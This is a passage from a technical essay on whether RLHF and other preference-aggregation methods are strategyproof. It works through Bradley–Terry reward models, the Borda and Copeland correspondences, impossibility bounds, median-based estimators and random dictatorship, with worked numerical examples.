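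Inconsistent annotators also rated requests as less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Removing them isn't clearly an improvement, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering leads to better models.

Strategyproofness is defined in terms of an agent's true preferences, *t*, so it can't help when an annotator has no settled *t*. No report she gives would count as honest, even if she had no incentive to lie.

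### What a designer can infer from a proof

If a mechanism is proven strategyproof, its designer can tell people that honesty can't hurt them, provided they care only about the outcomes in the model and the real procedure matches the one in the proof. Small departures from these conditions can matter. For instance, if a matching system lets applicants list only three programmes, an applicant may do better by leaving out a favourite that is sure to reject her.

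People may misreport even when a procedure is proven to make honesty their best strategy. In a second-price auction, for example, an overbidder can win the item instead of the bidder who values it most. People may also report honestly when there is no such proof, as German voters do when they stay loyal to candidates who have no chance of winning. Designers therefore have to test a procedure on people like those who will use it, preferably where their true preferences are known, as in the laboratory auctions, or nearly certain, as with the Israeli scholarships.

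Anyone who later uses the reports as data needs the same caution. An economist who took the Israeli rankings at face value would wrongly conclude that about a fifth of those applicants preferred not to receive money.

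## What voting rule does a learner apply to its labels, and can it be manipulated?

When people label the same example differently, a learning algorithm has to reconcile their labels, as a voting rule reconciles votes. It usually picks the answer that minimizes a loss, which measures how badly an answer fits the labels. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, therefore describe loss functions as implicit aggregation rules. Their examples range from learned auctions to the training of language models.

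In the simplest case, the learner chooses a single number. As with the facility on a street, minimizing squared errors gives the mean of the labels, and minimizing absolute errors gives the median. Under squared error, each label pulls the result towards itself in proportion to its distance, so a person can pull harder by exaggerating. Under absolute error, every label pulls equally hard regardless of distance.

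### Regression on labels from interested parties

Most learners fit a function instead of a single number, so a label for one input also affects the predictions for others. *Incentive compatible regression learning* (Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia, 2010) gives the example of the fashion chain Zara, which used store managers' requests to forecast demand. Managers often asked for more than they needed, especially when they suspected the warehouse was short of a popular item.

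Dekel and colleagues prove that absolute error removes this incentive under four conditions:

- Each person supplies the label for one input, which is fixed and publicly known.
- She cares only about the prediction for that input, and wants it as close as possible to her true label.
- The learner minimizes the total absolute error over a convex set of functions, such as the set of all straight lines.
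- If several functions fit equally well, the learner picks the one with the smallest norm, a measure of a function's overall size. Any other strictly convex measure would also do.

The learner is then group strategyproof. Whatever the others report, no group can misreport in a way that benefits one member without hurting another.

For example, suppose a learner fits a line through the origin, f(x) = wx, to three labels:

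| Person | Input *x* | True label | Slope that fits her label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Beth | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cleo | 3 | 6 | 2 |

The total absolute error is |w − 3| + 2|w − 1| + 3|w − 2|, which is lowest at a slope of 2. Least squares gives a slope of 25/14, or about 1.79. If Ada reports 20 instead of 3, the least-squares slope rises to exactly 3, which is what she wants, but the slope that minimizes absolute error stays at 2.

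The proof extends the argument about pulls. Suppose some people lie, the fitted function changes from *f* to *g*, and none of the liars is worse off. For every liar whose prediction changed, the first small step from *f* towards *g* must bring the prediction closer to her true label. But her true label was already pulling in that direction as hard as any label can, so the step reduces the error on the false labels by no more than it would on the true ones. Since *f* was the best fit to the true labels, the step can't reduce the error on either set. The total error is convex, so if a small step towards *g* doesn't reduce it, moving all the way to *g* doesn't either. So *f* fits the false labels as well as *g* does, and the tie-break picks the same function both times.

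Under squared error, people can gain by lying. Dekel and colleagues show this for any strictly convex loss that increases with the size of the error and whose slope grows without limit, again with a convex set of functions. Whenever the prediction misses a person's true label, she can bring it closer by lying, provided that for each label, some function in the set could produce it.

*Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) shows that a learner that minimizes absolute error is still group strategyproof if it gives some errors more weight than others or adds a convex penalty to the loss, such as one that discourages large coefficients.

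The guarantee fails when one person supplies several labels, even if the learner fits only a single number. Suppose Ada's true labels for three examples are 0, 0 and 10, Beth's two labels are both 10, and the learner takes the median. If both report honestly, the median is 10 and Ada's errors add up to 20. If Ada instead reports 0 three times, the median is 0 and her errors add up to 10. She gains by lying because her honest 10 moves the median away from 0, the value that minimizes her total error. Her lie raises the total error for both people from 20 to 30.

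When each person provides several labels, Dekel and colleagues obtain only limited guarantees without payments. For absolute error and some restricted sets of functions, they construct a different mechanism in which people gain little by lying and the total loss is at most three times the lowest possible. They prove a matching lower bound and give strong evidence that no comparable mechanism exists for richer sets of functions. Annotators who help train a language model usually label many examples, so this harder case applies to them.

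### From comparisons to a trained model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, annotators usually compare answers instead of giving them numbers. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the standard procedure:

1. A language model writes two answers to a prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Annotators do this for many prompts.
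2. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score.
3. They train the language model to produce answers that score well, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

The reward model in the second step normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model of choice. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of two answers, the model assumes that an annotator prefers *a* with probability

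σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. The chances depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them.

The developers choose the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most likely. This amounts to minimizing the sum, over all comparisons, of

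log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

The slope of this loss never exceeds 1, however wrong the scores are. Dekel and colleagues point out that their negative theorem doesn't cover a loss of this form. Their setting also involves numerical labels rather than comparisons, so it takes a separate argument to show whether annotators can gain by misreporting comparisons.

The third step produces a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. If training finds the best possible policy, the probability of an answer *y* is proportional to

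π₀(y) · exp(β r(y)),

where π₀(*y*) is its probability before this step and β controls how hard training pushes towards high scores. When β is close to 0, the policy hardly changes. As β grows, the policy concentrates on the answer with the highest score.

### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that everyone's choices come from a single set of scores and that annotators differ only by chance. If their preferences really differ, the fitted scores are a compromise between them. The reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts if it can give each answer any score, annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, and there are enough labels to reveal what share of annotators prefers each answer in each pair.

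To prove this, write P(*a*, *b*) for the share of annotators who prefer *a* to *b*. Raising the score of *a* slightly changes the loss from its comparisons with *b* at the rate σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a, b). When the fit is best, these rates must add up to zero over all the other answers:

Σ P(a, b) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)).

The left side is the average number of answers that an annotator ranks below *a*, which is the Borda count of *a* divided by the number of annotators. The right side is the fitted model's prediction of that average. If we add 1/2 to both sides, counting *a* as tied with itself, the sum on the right covers the same answers for every *a* and increases with *r*(*a*). One answer therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

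The five voters from the first example can serve as annotators who compare four answers, A to D. With D's score set to 0, the best fit is:

| Answer | Borda points, all honest | Fitted score | Borda points, one B-supporter buries A | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 1.94 | 9 | 1.10 |
| B | 10 | 1.69 | 10 | 1.32 |
| C | 6 | 0.76 | 7 | 0.67 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The annotator who buries A labels her comparisons as if her ranking were B C D A instead of B A C D. She reverses two of her six labels, A against C and A against D, and B gets the highest score.

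Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind the proof to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work, which came before Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) restated the result for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. If all annotators prefer one answer to every other, raising its score always improves the fit, so no best fit exists. Their paper solves this by adding a small penalty on the squares of the scores. The ranking still follows the Borda count because the penalty adds a term that increases with *r*(*a*) to the right side of the identity.

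Siththaranjan and colleagues studied any influence on people's choices that is missing from the reward model's input, including the annotator's identity. In their example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users gain 1 unit of utility when the grant is left out, while the other 20 per cent lose 10. Leaving it out lowers average utility by 1.2 units, but answers that do so win four comparisons in five, so RLHF favours them.

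Numerical ratings would record how strongly annotators prefer an answer, which comparisons leave out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that fitting utilities by least squares gives each answer its average utility. But annotators could shift this average in their favor by exaggerating their ratings. Comparisons prevent an annotator from overstating how much better an answer is, but she can still bury a rival answer by ranking it below ones she thinks are worse.

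### What the Borda result depends on

The first condition is that annotators compare all pairs equally often. In practice, a language model generates some answers more often than others. Halpern and colleagues show that the score then follows a weighted Borda count, which is the chance that an annotator prefers an answer to another one drawn from the same model. The weights can decide whether a lie works. In the five-person example, burying A makes B the top answer only if C and D together account for more than a third of the answers drawn. If they are rarer than that, A still wins, because the annotator seldom sees A paired with C or D.

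The second is that the reward model can give every answer any score. A real one calculates scores from features of the answer, so changing one score also changes others. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that such a model can contradict a unanimous preference, which the Borda count never does.

One of their constructions needs only a single annotator. Describe each answer by two features, *x* and *y*, and suppose her utility is x/2 + y. The reward model uses w₁x + w₂y, with weights whose squares must add up to 1. For three answers, the best fit has weights of about 1.00 and 0.06:

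| Answer | *x* | *y* | Her utility | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c* | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

She prefers *c* to *b*, but the reward model ranks *b* higher. The weights are limited, and the learner uses nearly all of what the limit allows to separate *a* from the other two, because this reduces the loss much more than ranking *b* and *c* correctly would.

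Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement between annotators can restrict the weights in the same way, even without an explicit limit. They prove that the learned model can violate unanimous preferences when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded weights. These constructed cases show that the link to Borda is exact only for an idealized learner, but they don't show how often large reward models make such errors.

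The last condition is that the training data record how annotators divided on each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority's choice and treat the minority's labels as noise. P(*a*, *b*) is then 1 or 0, so the left side of the equation is the number of majority contests that *a* wins, which is the score the Copeland rule ranks by.

Copeland resists the lie in the example better than Borda does. With honest labels, A beats each of the other answers. When one B-supporter buries A, A's majorities over C and D shrink from 4–1 to 3–2, but it still wins every contest. If both bury A, it loses to C and D. B and C then tie with two wins each, so the lie succeeds if the tie-break favours B. Taking majorities first therefore doesn't make the learner safe from manipulation, and it discards the size of each majority.

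### Two results that seem to conflict

Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude from the Borda result that annotators have an incentive to misreport. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) also finds that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof. But according to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026), RLHF that pools everyone's labels approaches a strategyproof rule as annotators become more consistent.

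Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each annotator's utility is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. Each annotator labels a fixed set of comparisons, choosing between answers at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities. These probabilities are based on her true weights if she is honest and on some other weights if she is strategic. The paper examines two methods designed for annotators with diverse preferences, neither of which is strategyproof. One maximizes a cautious estimate of average utility, and the other maximizes the utility of the worst-off annotator.

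They also prove that, under the method that maximizes average utility, one strategic annotator can in the worst case reduce that average from near its maximum to almost zero. In their construction, she disagrees with everyone else and claims to care strongly about a feature that nobody values. For example, if only the answer she wants has a table, she can pretend to care strongly about tables.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that utilities are weighted sums of features, but they study ordinary pooled RLHF and use the trained model differently, to choose between pairs of options. It chooses *a* over *b* with probability σ(r(a) − r(b)). If these pairs have the same distribution as the training pairs, each person's average utility is the same as under a lottery. For each pair, the lottery draws one of the annotators who labelled it, with probability equal to her share of the labels, and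 copies her choice.

The equation from the Borda proof explains why, at least when each answer can have its own score. It requires the model to choose each answer as often as the annotators did, counted over all pairs. An agent's average utility depends only on how often the model chooses each answer, so copying a random annotator gives her the same average. The model doesn't have to match the annotators on every pair. In the example, three of the five annotators (60 per cent) prefer A to B, but the fitted model chooses A over B only 56 per cent of the time. It makes up for this by choosing A over D 87 per cent of the time, although only 80 per cent of the annotators do.

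If annotators always choose the answer they prefer, the lottery is strategyproof for the same reason that drawing a ballot at random is. In Gibbard's terms, it is a mixture of unilateral rules. If each annotator's share of the labels doesn't vary from pair to pair, the lottery also gives the same average utility as drawing one annotator and letting her decide every query.

### Directions and intensities

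Wojtowicz and colleagues reconcile their result with that of Kleine Buening and colleagues by considering what annotators can misstate. When an annotator's choices are partly random, how consistently she chooses an answer reveals how strongly she prefers it, so she can exaggerate the strength of her preferences by choosing more consistently than her true utilities imply. An annotator who always picks the answer she prefers can't choose more consistently. She can misstate only which answer she prefers, and under the lottery that never helps her.

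Suppose the B-supporter values B at 3, A at 2, C at 1 and D at 0, and her honest choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. She then picks B over A 73 per cent of the time. If she always picks the answer she values more, her average utility under the lottery rises by about 0.05 per query.

It's debatable whether this should count as manipulation. If the annotator's inconsistency comes from carelessness, the supposed lie is just reading the answers more carefully. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting in terms of probabilities to separate strategic lying from correcting noise after the fact. But under this definition, an annotator who always picks the answer she truly prefers is also misreporting.

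Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the gap between pooled RLHF and the strategyproof rule shrinks exponentially as annotators become more consistent. The rate depends on the smallest difference in quality that each annotator sees within any pair the model might face. Two answers from a chatbot can be almost equally good, so annotators may have to be extremely consistent before this result guarantees a small gap.

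### The same lie under different policies

Distinguishing directions from intensities resolves only part of the conflict. The ballot B C D A misstates only directions, because the annotator reverses two of her labels. Whether this benefits her depends on how the policy uses the scores.

If the policy always gives the answer with the highest score, honest labels produce A, which she values at 2. Burying A produces B, which she values at 3, so she gains 1.

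Now suppose the model instead faces random pairs and answers in proportion to the labels. Across the six pairs, the chance that it gives a particular answer is that answer's Borda points divided by 30, the total for all four. With honest labels, her average utility is

(11 × 2 + 10 × 3 + 6 × 1 + 3 × 0) / 30 = 58/30.

Burying A now lowers her average by 0.1 per query, to 55/30, because it takes two points from A and gives one each to C and D. No other ranking can help her either, because she does best by giving the most points to the answer she values most, the next most to her second choice, and so on. This holds for any utilities that fit her true ranking.

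Both calculations use the same Borda points. If the policy picks the top answer and the leaders are close, a small change in points can decide the winner, so she can gain by taking points from a rival even if they go to worse answers. If each answer's chance is proportional to its points, every point she gives to C or D makes that worse answer more likely to be chosen.

The requirement that the pairs in training and in use have the same distribution also matters. Suppose annotators compare all six pairs, but users only ask the trained model to choose between A and B. Burying A changes none of the labels for that pair, but it still lowers A's score relative to B's because the model also learns about A from its comparisons with C and D. The chance that the model chooses B rises from 44 to 55 per cent, and she gains about 0.12 per query.

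A chatbot usually writes its own answer instead of choosing between two that someone gives it. Suppose it can choose any of the four answers, all equally likely before the last step of training. The formula for the best policy then shows how the value of the lie changes with β:

| Use of the trained model | Her average gain from burying A |
|---|---|
| Random pairs, in proportion to the labels | −0.10 |
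| Only A against B, after training on all pairs | +0.12 |
| Any of the four answers, β = 1 | −0.11 |
| Any of the four answers, β = 2 | +0.02 |
| Any of the four answers, β = 3 | +0.19 |
| Always the answer with the highest score | +1 |

When β is small, training favours high-scoring answers only weakly, so the model still gives C and D fairly often and the lie leaves her worse off. She starts to benefit when β reaches about 1.9. That threshold is specific to these five people and her utilities, but whenever a lie changes the top-scoring answer to one the annotator prefers, it will benefit the annotator if β is large enough.

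## Which impossibility results bind a trained model, and what can be achieved without payments?

A developer who trains one model on many people's labels has to choose a single policy for all of them, just as a group has to elect a single alternative. How far the voting theorems limit that choice depends mainly on what preferences annotators can have. If they can value answers in any way, every strategyproof method does badly in some cases. If their preferences are simpler, some other methods become strategyproof or nearly so, but only under assumptions that may not hold for a real chatbot.

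### The premises in training

In training, the alternatives are policies, and there are always far more than three of them. An annotator ranks policies by the average reward she gives their answers. A policy assigns probabilities to answers, so it is already a lottery, and the relevant classical results are Gibbard's and Hylland's on random rules.

Those results assume that agents may value the alternatives in any way. Most theoretical work on RLHF instead assumes that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of its features. For example, an annotator with weights (θ₁, θ₂) values an answer with features (φ₁, φ₂) at θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂.

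This can rule out many rankings. If length were the only feature, every annotator would like either the longest or the shortest answer best, so a majority vote between those two would be strategyproof. But if every answer has a feature of its own, annotators can rank the answers in any order, and the voting theorems apply in full.

### Two annotators and two answers

Kleine Buening and colleagues give a small example of how an annotator can gain by lying about her weights. Answer *a* has features (1/2, 1/2) and answer *b* has (3/4, 0). One annotator's weights are (1, 0) and the other's are (0, 1), so they value the answers as follows:

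| | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second annotator | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 3/8 |

Suppose the developer has enough labels to learn the reported weights exactly and picks the answer with the highest average reward. If both annotators label honestly, the developer picks *a*. If the first annotator instead labels as if her weights were (1, −1), *a* appears to be worth 0 to her, so its average reward falls to 1/4 and *b* wins. Her true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the other annotator's falls from 1/2 to 0.

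Maximizing the lowest utility among the annotators doesn't remove the incentive to lie. If the second annotator's weights are (1/2, 1/2), she values *a* at 1/2 and *b* at 3/8, and honest labels again produce *a*. The same lie makes *a* seem worthless to the first annotator, so the developer switches to *b*.

### The 1/k bound

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method with *k* annotators achieves at most 1/*k* of the highest possible average utility. Their proof turns the training method into a voting rule.

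Suppose a single prompt has *m* possible answers, each with its own feature. Each ballot a voter might cast can be matched to an annotator who values her first choice at 1, her second at 1 − δ and her *j*th at δ(*m* − *j*) for *j* ≥ 3, where δ is tiny. Her top two answers are worth about 1 to her and the rest almost nothing. Running the training method on these annotators selects an answer for each profile of ballots, so the method acts as a voting rule. If the method is strategyproof and doesn't use chance, the same is true of the voting rule, which must then have either a dictator or at most two answers that can ever win.

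In either case, the winner can have far less total value than another answer. If there is a dictator and everyone else ranks her favourite last and her second choice first, her favourite wins with a total value of 1, while her second choice has a total value of almost *k*. If only two of at least four answers can win and all the annotators rank those two at the bottom, the winner has a total value of almost zero, while another answer has a total value of *k*. Collecting more labels can't help, because the problem remains even when the developer knows the reported preferences exactly.

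The preprint extends this argument to random policies by using a version of Gibbard's theorem that allows only mixtures of dictatorial and duple rules. Gibbard's theorem allows mixtures of unilateral and duple rules, and not all unilateral rules are dictatorial. For example, a method could draw an annotator at random and toss a coin between her top two answers. This is strategyproof, and in the preprint's example, where all annotators have the same second choice, it picks that answer half the time. The proof assumes that no strategyproof method can do this.

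A shorter argument still proves the ratio of 1/*k* for random policies. Suppose each of the *k* annotators wants a different answer and values all the others at 0. The probabilities of these *k* answers add up to at most 1, so at least one annotator gets hers with probability at most 1/*k*. If her utilities are multiplied by a million, she still ranks all policies in the same order, so a strategyproof method must give her answer the same probability as before. If the probability rose, she could have gained earlier by pretending to care more, and if it fell, she could gain now by pretending to care less. The best policy would now always give her answer, because the other annotators' utilities are negligible beside hers, but the method does so with probability at most 1/*k*.

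Therefore, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/*k*. If no annotator assigns a negative value to any answer, picking an annotator at random and giving her favourite answer guarantees 1/*k*, because each annotator has a 1/*k* chance of getting her favourite.

Both arguments need a set of possible rewards rich enough that an annotator can value one answer highly without valuing similar ones. They also need annotators who disagree in a particular way about what is valuable. With a thousand annotators, the bound is 1/1,000, but this doesn't mean that a strategyproof method would usually lose 99.9 per cent of the possible utility.

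A developer could instead give up strategyproofness and look for methods that are harder to manipulate. An and Du suggest rules that elect Condorcet winners, or models that represent differences between annotators explicitly. A rule that elects Condorcet winners must still reward lying at some preference profiles. Both methods in the two-annotator example already treat annotators separately, and they still reward lying.

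### Medians of estimated weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that leaves annotators a small incentive to lie but can achieve higher average utility. They call it Pessimistic Median of MLEs. (An MLE, or maximum-likelihood estimate, is here the set of weights that makes an annotator's labels most probable.) It has five steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from her own labels.
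2. Around each estimate, construct a confidence set, which contains the weights that are plausible given her labels. More labels make it smaller.
3. Choose one set of weights from each annotator's confidence set and take the median weight for each feature. Repeating this for every possible choice gives a set of plausible medians.
4. Score each policy by its average reward under the plausible median that is worst for it.
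5. Deploy the policy with the highest score.

To see how the median discourages lying, suppose that the developer knows the reported weights exactly, and that a policy can set the average formality and the average detail of its answers independently, each anywhere from −1 to 1. Three annotators have these weights:

| | Formality | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 2 | −1 |
| Second annotator | 1 | 3 |
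| Third annotator | −1 | 1 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |

Both medians are positive, so the best policy sets both features to 1. The third annotator wants less formality, but the median stays at 1 even if she reports −100. If the developer used the mean, she could report −4, which would make the mean negative and the answers informal, raising her utility from 0 to 2.

The policy raises a feature as far as it can if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as it can if the median is negative, so only the sign of each median matters. With an odd number of annotators, this amounts to a separate majority vote on each feature.

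#### Why the method needs a box

The argument requires the feasible combinations of average features to form a box, as they do in votes on several budgets. The earlier example with two answers violates this condition because, although a policy can mix *a* and *b* in any proportion, more of the first feature always means less of the second.

Suppose three annotators with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 1) evaluate those two answers. The median weights are 1 and 1, so *a* scores 1, *b* scores 3/4 and *a* wins. If the first annotator reports (3, 0), the medians become 3 and 1. Answer *b* then wins by 2.25 to 2, and her true utility rises from 1/2 to 3/4. Chatbot answers involve similar trade-offs, since an answer can't be both as short and as thorough as possible.

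#### How much can a liar gain?

If the box condition holds and the developer knows the reported weights exactly, the method is strategyproof. When the developer has to estimate them from labels, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *p*, an annotator can gain at most

C · κ · √((d + log(k/p)) / n).

Here *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of comparisons she labels and *C* is a constant. The factor κ is larger if her comparisons reveal little about features that matter for some policy. She can't change κ by lying, because it depends on which comparisons she receives and not on how she labels them. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons.

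The remaining incentive to misreport comes from uncertainty about the signs of an annotator's preference weights. If she slightly prefers formal answers, her confidence set may also include negative weights on formality, and the cautious scoring may then work against her. She can keep those weights positive by exaggerating her preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that this exaggeration doesn't weaken their guarantee for average utility, because it leaves the signs unchanged.

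The constant *C* can be large. If rewards range from −5 to 5, it includes a factor of about 150. When one answer is much better than another, the annotator nearly always chooses it, so her labels give little information about the size of the difference.

#### How much utility is lost?

A second bound limits how far the average utility of the chosen policy can fall below the best possible:

C₁ · √(d log(k/p) / k) + C₂ · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/p)) / n).

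The first term is the loss from using medians instead of means, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The second comes from errors in estimating the weights, where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy's features. This second term grows with *k*. With ten times as many annotators, each would have to label about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep it the same size.

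The first term is correct only if the median weight approaches the mean weight as the number of annotators grows. This happens when weights are distributed symmetrically, but the preprint states it for asymmetric distributions too, where it can fail. In the college-advice example, the median gain from leaving out the Pell Grant is 1 and the mean is −1.2, however many people take part, so a median rule would leave out the grant and lower average utility. When the feasible set is a box, only the signs of the weights matter, so the method approaches the best policy only if the median and mean weights have the same sign for each feature.

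### Voting on queries

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the box assumption by letting annotators vote on decisions instead of features. In their setting, the model chooses between two options at a time, such as two patients who need a kidney or two chatbot answers. They call each pair a query.

For a query *q*, let *d*(*q*) be the features of the first option minus those of the second, and *p*(*q*) the probability that the model chooses the first. Compared with a model that tosses a coin every time, an annotator with weights θ gains θ · ψ on average, where

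ψ = E[(p(q) − 1/2) · d(q)]

and E is the average over the queries that the model will face. Wojtowicz and colleagues call ψ the model's impact vector. Two models with the same impact are equally good for every annotator, even if they decide individual queries differently.

A simple way to use this is to hold a vote on each query. Each annotator's reported weights determine her vote, and a rule combines the votes. The rule may be majority rule, a two-thirds rule or a random draw, and it may differ between queries. The only requirements are that an extra vote for an option never makes it less likely to win, and that an option everyone votes for always wins.

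An annotator cannot gain by voting dishonestly, because her utility is a sum over queries and her vote on each query affects only one term. Exaggeration has no effect because every vote counts only as yes or no. By contrast, Wojtowicz and colleagues show that in ordinary pooled RLHF with noisy labels, an annotator can always gain by exaggerating her weights further, so she has no best report.

#### One model for all the votes

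The results of these votes may form a majority cycle, which a model that scores each option can't reproduce. But if the cycle has three options and each pair is equally common, following the majority and tossing a coin both produce each option a third of the time, so a model that tosses a coin gives every annotator the same average utility as the majority votes would.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can always match the votes in this way, either exactly or as closely as one likes. The possible impacts form a symmetric, convex shape. Each impact inside the shape comes from exactly one set of model weights, apart from differences that don't affect any query. Impacts on the boundary, such as the one produced when all annotators agree on every query, can only be approached by letting the weights grow without limit.

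The designer can therefore compile a random dictatorship into one model. She fixes each annotator's probability of being drawn, works out how each annotator would decide every query, and averages these decisions in proportion to the probabilities. She then calculates the impact of the averaged decisions and finds the model weights that produce it. The scores fitted to the five honest annotators in the previous section are an example, since a model that uses them on random pairs matches a random dictatorship of the five.

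The probabilities must not depend on what annotators report. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that annotators report their weights directly. If a developer has to estimate the weights from noisy labels, an annotator who barely prefers one option may again want to exaggerate, to keep an estimation error from switching her vote to the other.

#### Why more rules are strategyproof here

A majority vote on every query is strategyproof, even though it is neither a dictatorship nor a lottery. The classical theorems don't rule this out, because they require that no voter can gain by misreporting even under preferences that are impossible in this model.

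For example, suppose an annotator wants a chatbot to answer two questions in the same tone. She would most like both answers to be formal, but would rather have two informal answers than one of each. The other annotators' votes already guarantee that the second answer will be informal, and her vote decides the first. If she votes honestly for a formal answer, she gets one of each, so she does better by voting for an informal one.

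This can't happen if her utility is a sum over queries, because the value of a formal answer to the first query then doesn't depend on the answer to the second. Suppose she likes two formal answers best and two informal answers second best. The utilities of these two pairs must add up to the same total as the utilities of the two mixed pairs, which is impossible if she ranks both mixed pairs lower. Two queries give four possible pairs of decisions, and at most 8 of the 24 ways to rank them are possible with additive utility. Honesty therefore has to be optimal for fewer kinds of agents, so more rules are strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that nobody has found an explicit description of all strategyproof rules for agents who maximize expected utility, even for lotteries over finitely many alternatives.

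### What random dictatorship loses

A compiled random dictatorship can waste all of the gain that a better model would achieve. Suppose two queries are equally common, and two annotators gain or lose these amounts if the model chooses the first option instead of the second:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Second annotator | −0.9 | −1.1 |
| Total | 0.2 | −0.2 |

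The model with the highest total utility chooses the first option in query 1 and the second option in query 2. But one annotator would choose the first option both times, and the other would choose the second both times. A random dictatorship therefore chooses the first option with the same probability in both queries. Whatever the probability of drawing each annotator, it does no better than tossing a coin, because its gain on one query cancels its loss on the other.

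Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general version, which applies when welfare counts more than one person and the queries differ in at least two independent ways. For any random dictatorship and any fraction above zero, there is a set of preferences under which the dictatorship achieves less than that fraction of the best possible gain. Their proof also uses strong disagreements that cancel out in the total, leaving a weak common interest that hardly affects how any one annotator would decide.

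This is consistent with the earlier guarantee of 1/*k* because the two results measure utility from different starting points. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure gains over coin tossing, and by that measure the lottery in the table produces no gain. If we instead give each annotator a utility of 0 for the option she likes less in each query, the best model has a total utility of 2.2 over the two queries. Drawing the annotators with equal probability gives 2.0, or 91 per cent of the best.

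The losses were smaller in data from real people. Wojtowicz and colleagues used each person's choices in four datasets to estimate her weights, then calculated how much of the best possible gain over coin tossing an equal-chance random dictatorship would give up:

| Dataset | Choices between | Gain lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney Allocation | Patients | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Community Alignment | Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
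| 412 Food Rescue | Recipients of donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Moral Machine | Groups of characters in trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The margin is the difference between the shares of people who favour each option, so 0.60 means an 80 to 20 split. The loss is smaller when people agree more. In the food data, the 19 participants mostly agreed on which features were good but weighted those features differently enough to disagree about many choices.

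Community Alignment, with 2,387 annotators, is the dataset closest to ordinary chatbot training. Some annotators would still be worse off under the random dictatorship than with a coin-tossing model. But utilities varied less between annotators under the random dictatorship than under pooled RLHF or the model with the highest average utility, at least when annotators' choices were nearly deterministic.

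These figures are calculated from existing choices, made by people who weren't responding to a random dictatorship. They also depend on how the researchers compared annotators' strengths of preference, since a careless annotator appears to care less than a careful one.

### Non-linear rewards and changing representations

The assumption of linear rewards still allows for preferences that aren't linear in the original features. If people like answers of medium length best, a developer can add the square of length as another feature, and the reward becomes linear in the two features. When Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared features to their four datasets, predictions clearly improved only for kidney allocation. According to the fitted models, a developer who ignored the squares would have lost at most 4.0 per cent of the best possible gain. This test measured only welfare, so it doesn't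 show whether annotators could gain by lying.

Adding features weakens the median method's guarantees, because both of its bounds grow with the square root of *d*. A richer set of features can also restore the conditions for the 1/*k* bound when the model must choose one answer from many.

Voting on queries doesn't require rewards to be linear in the chosen features if annotators vote on every query and their utilities add up across queries. Linearity matters when a developer replaces the votes with one model, because two models with the same impact are equally good only for annotators whose rewards are linear in those features. If the features omit something an annotator cares about, such as humour, the model may be much better or worse for her than the votes it replaces.

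Kleine Buening and colleagues leave non-linear reward functions, restricted sets of policies and other models of choice to future work. Policy restrictions matter in practice because developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour, so the model may be unable to reach every corner of the box.

Another problem is that training a large language model usually changes its internal representation of text, from which it computes rewards or answers. Wojtowicz and colleagues' guarantees hold exactly for the available models if developers keep this representation fixed and train only a linear layer on top of it. If training changes the representation, the guarantees apply only to an approximation, and the researchers leave the size of the error to future work. An annotator's labels could then affect how the model interprets everyone else's labels as well as her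 own, which the existing proofs don't cover.

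## Can pay or weighting make annotators honest?

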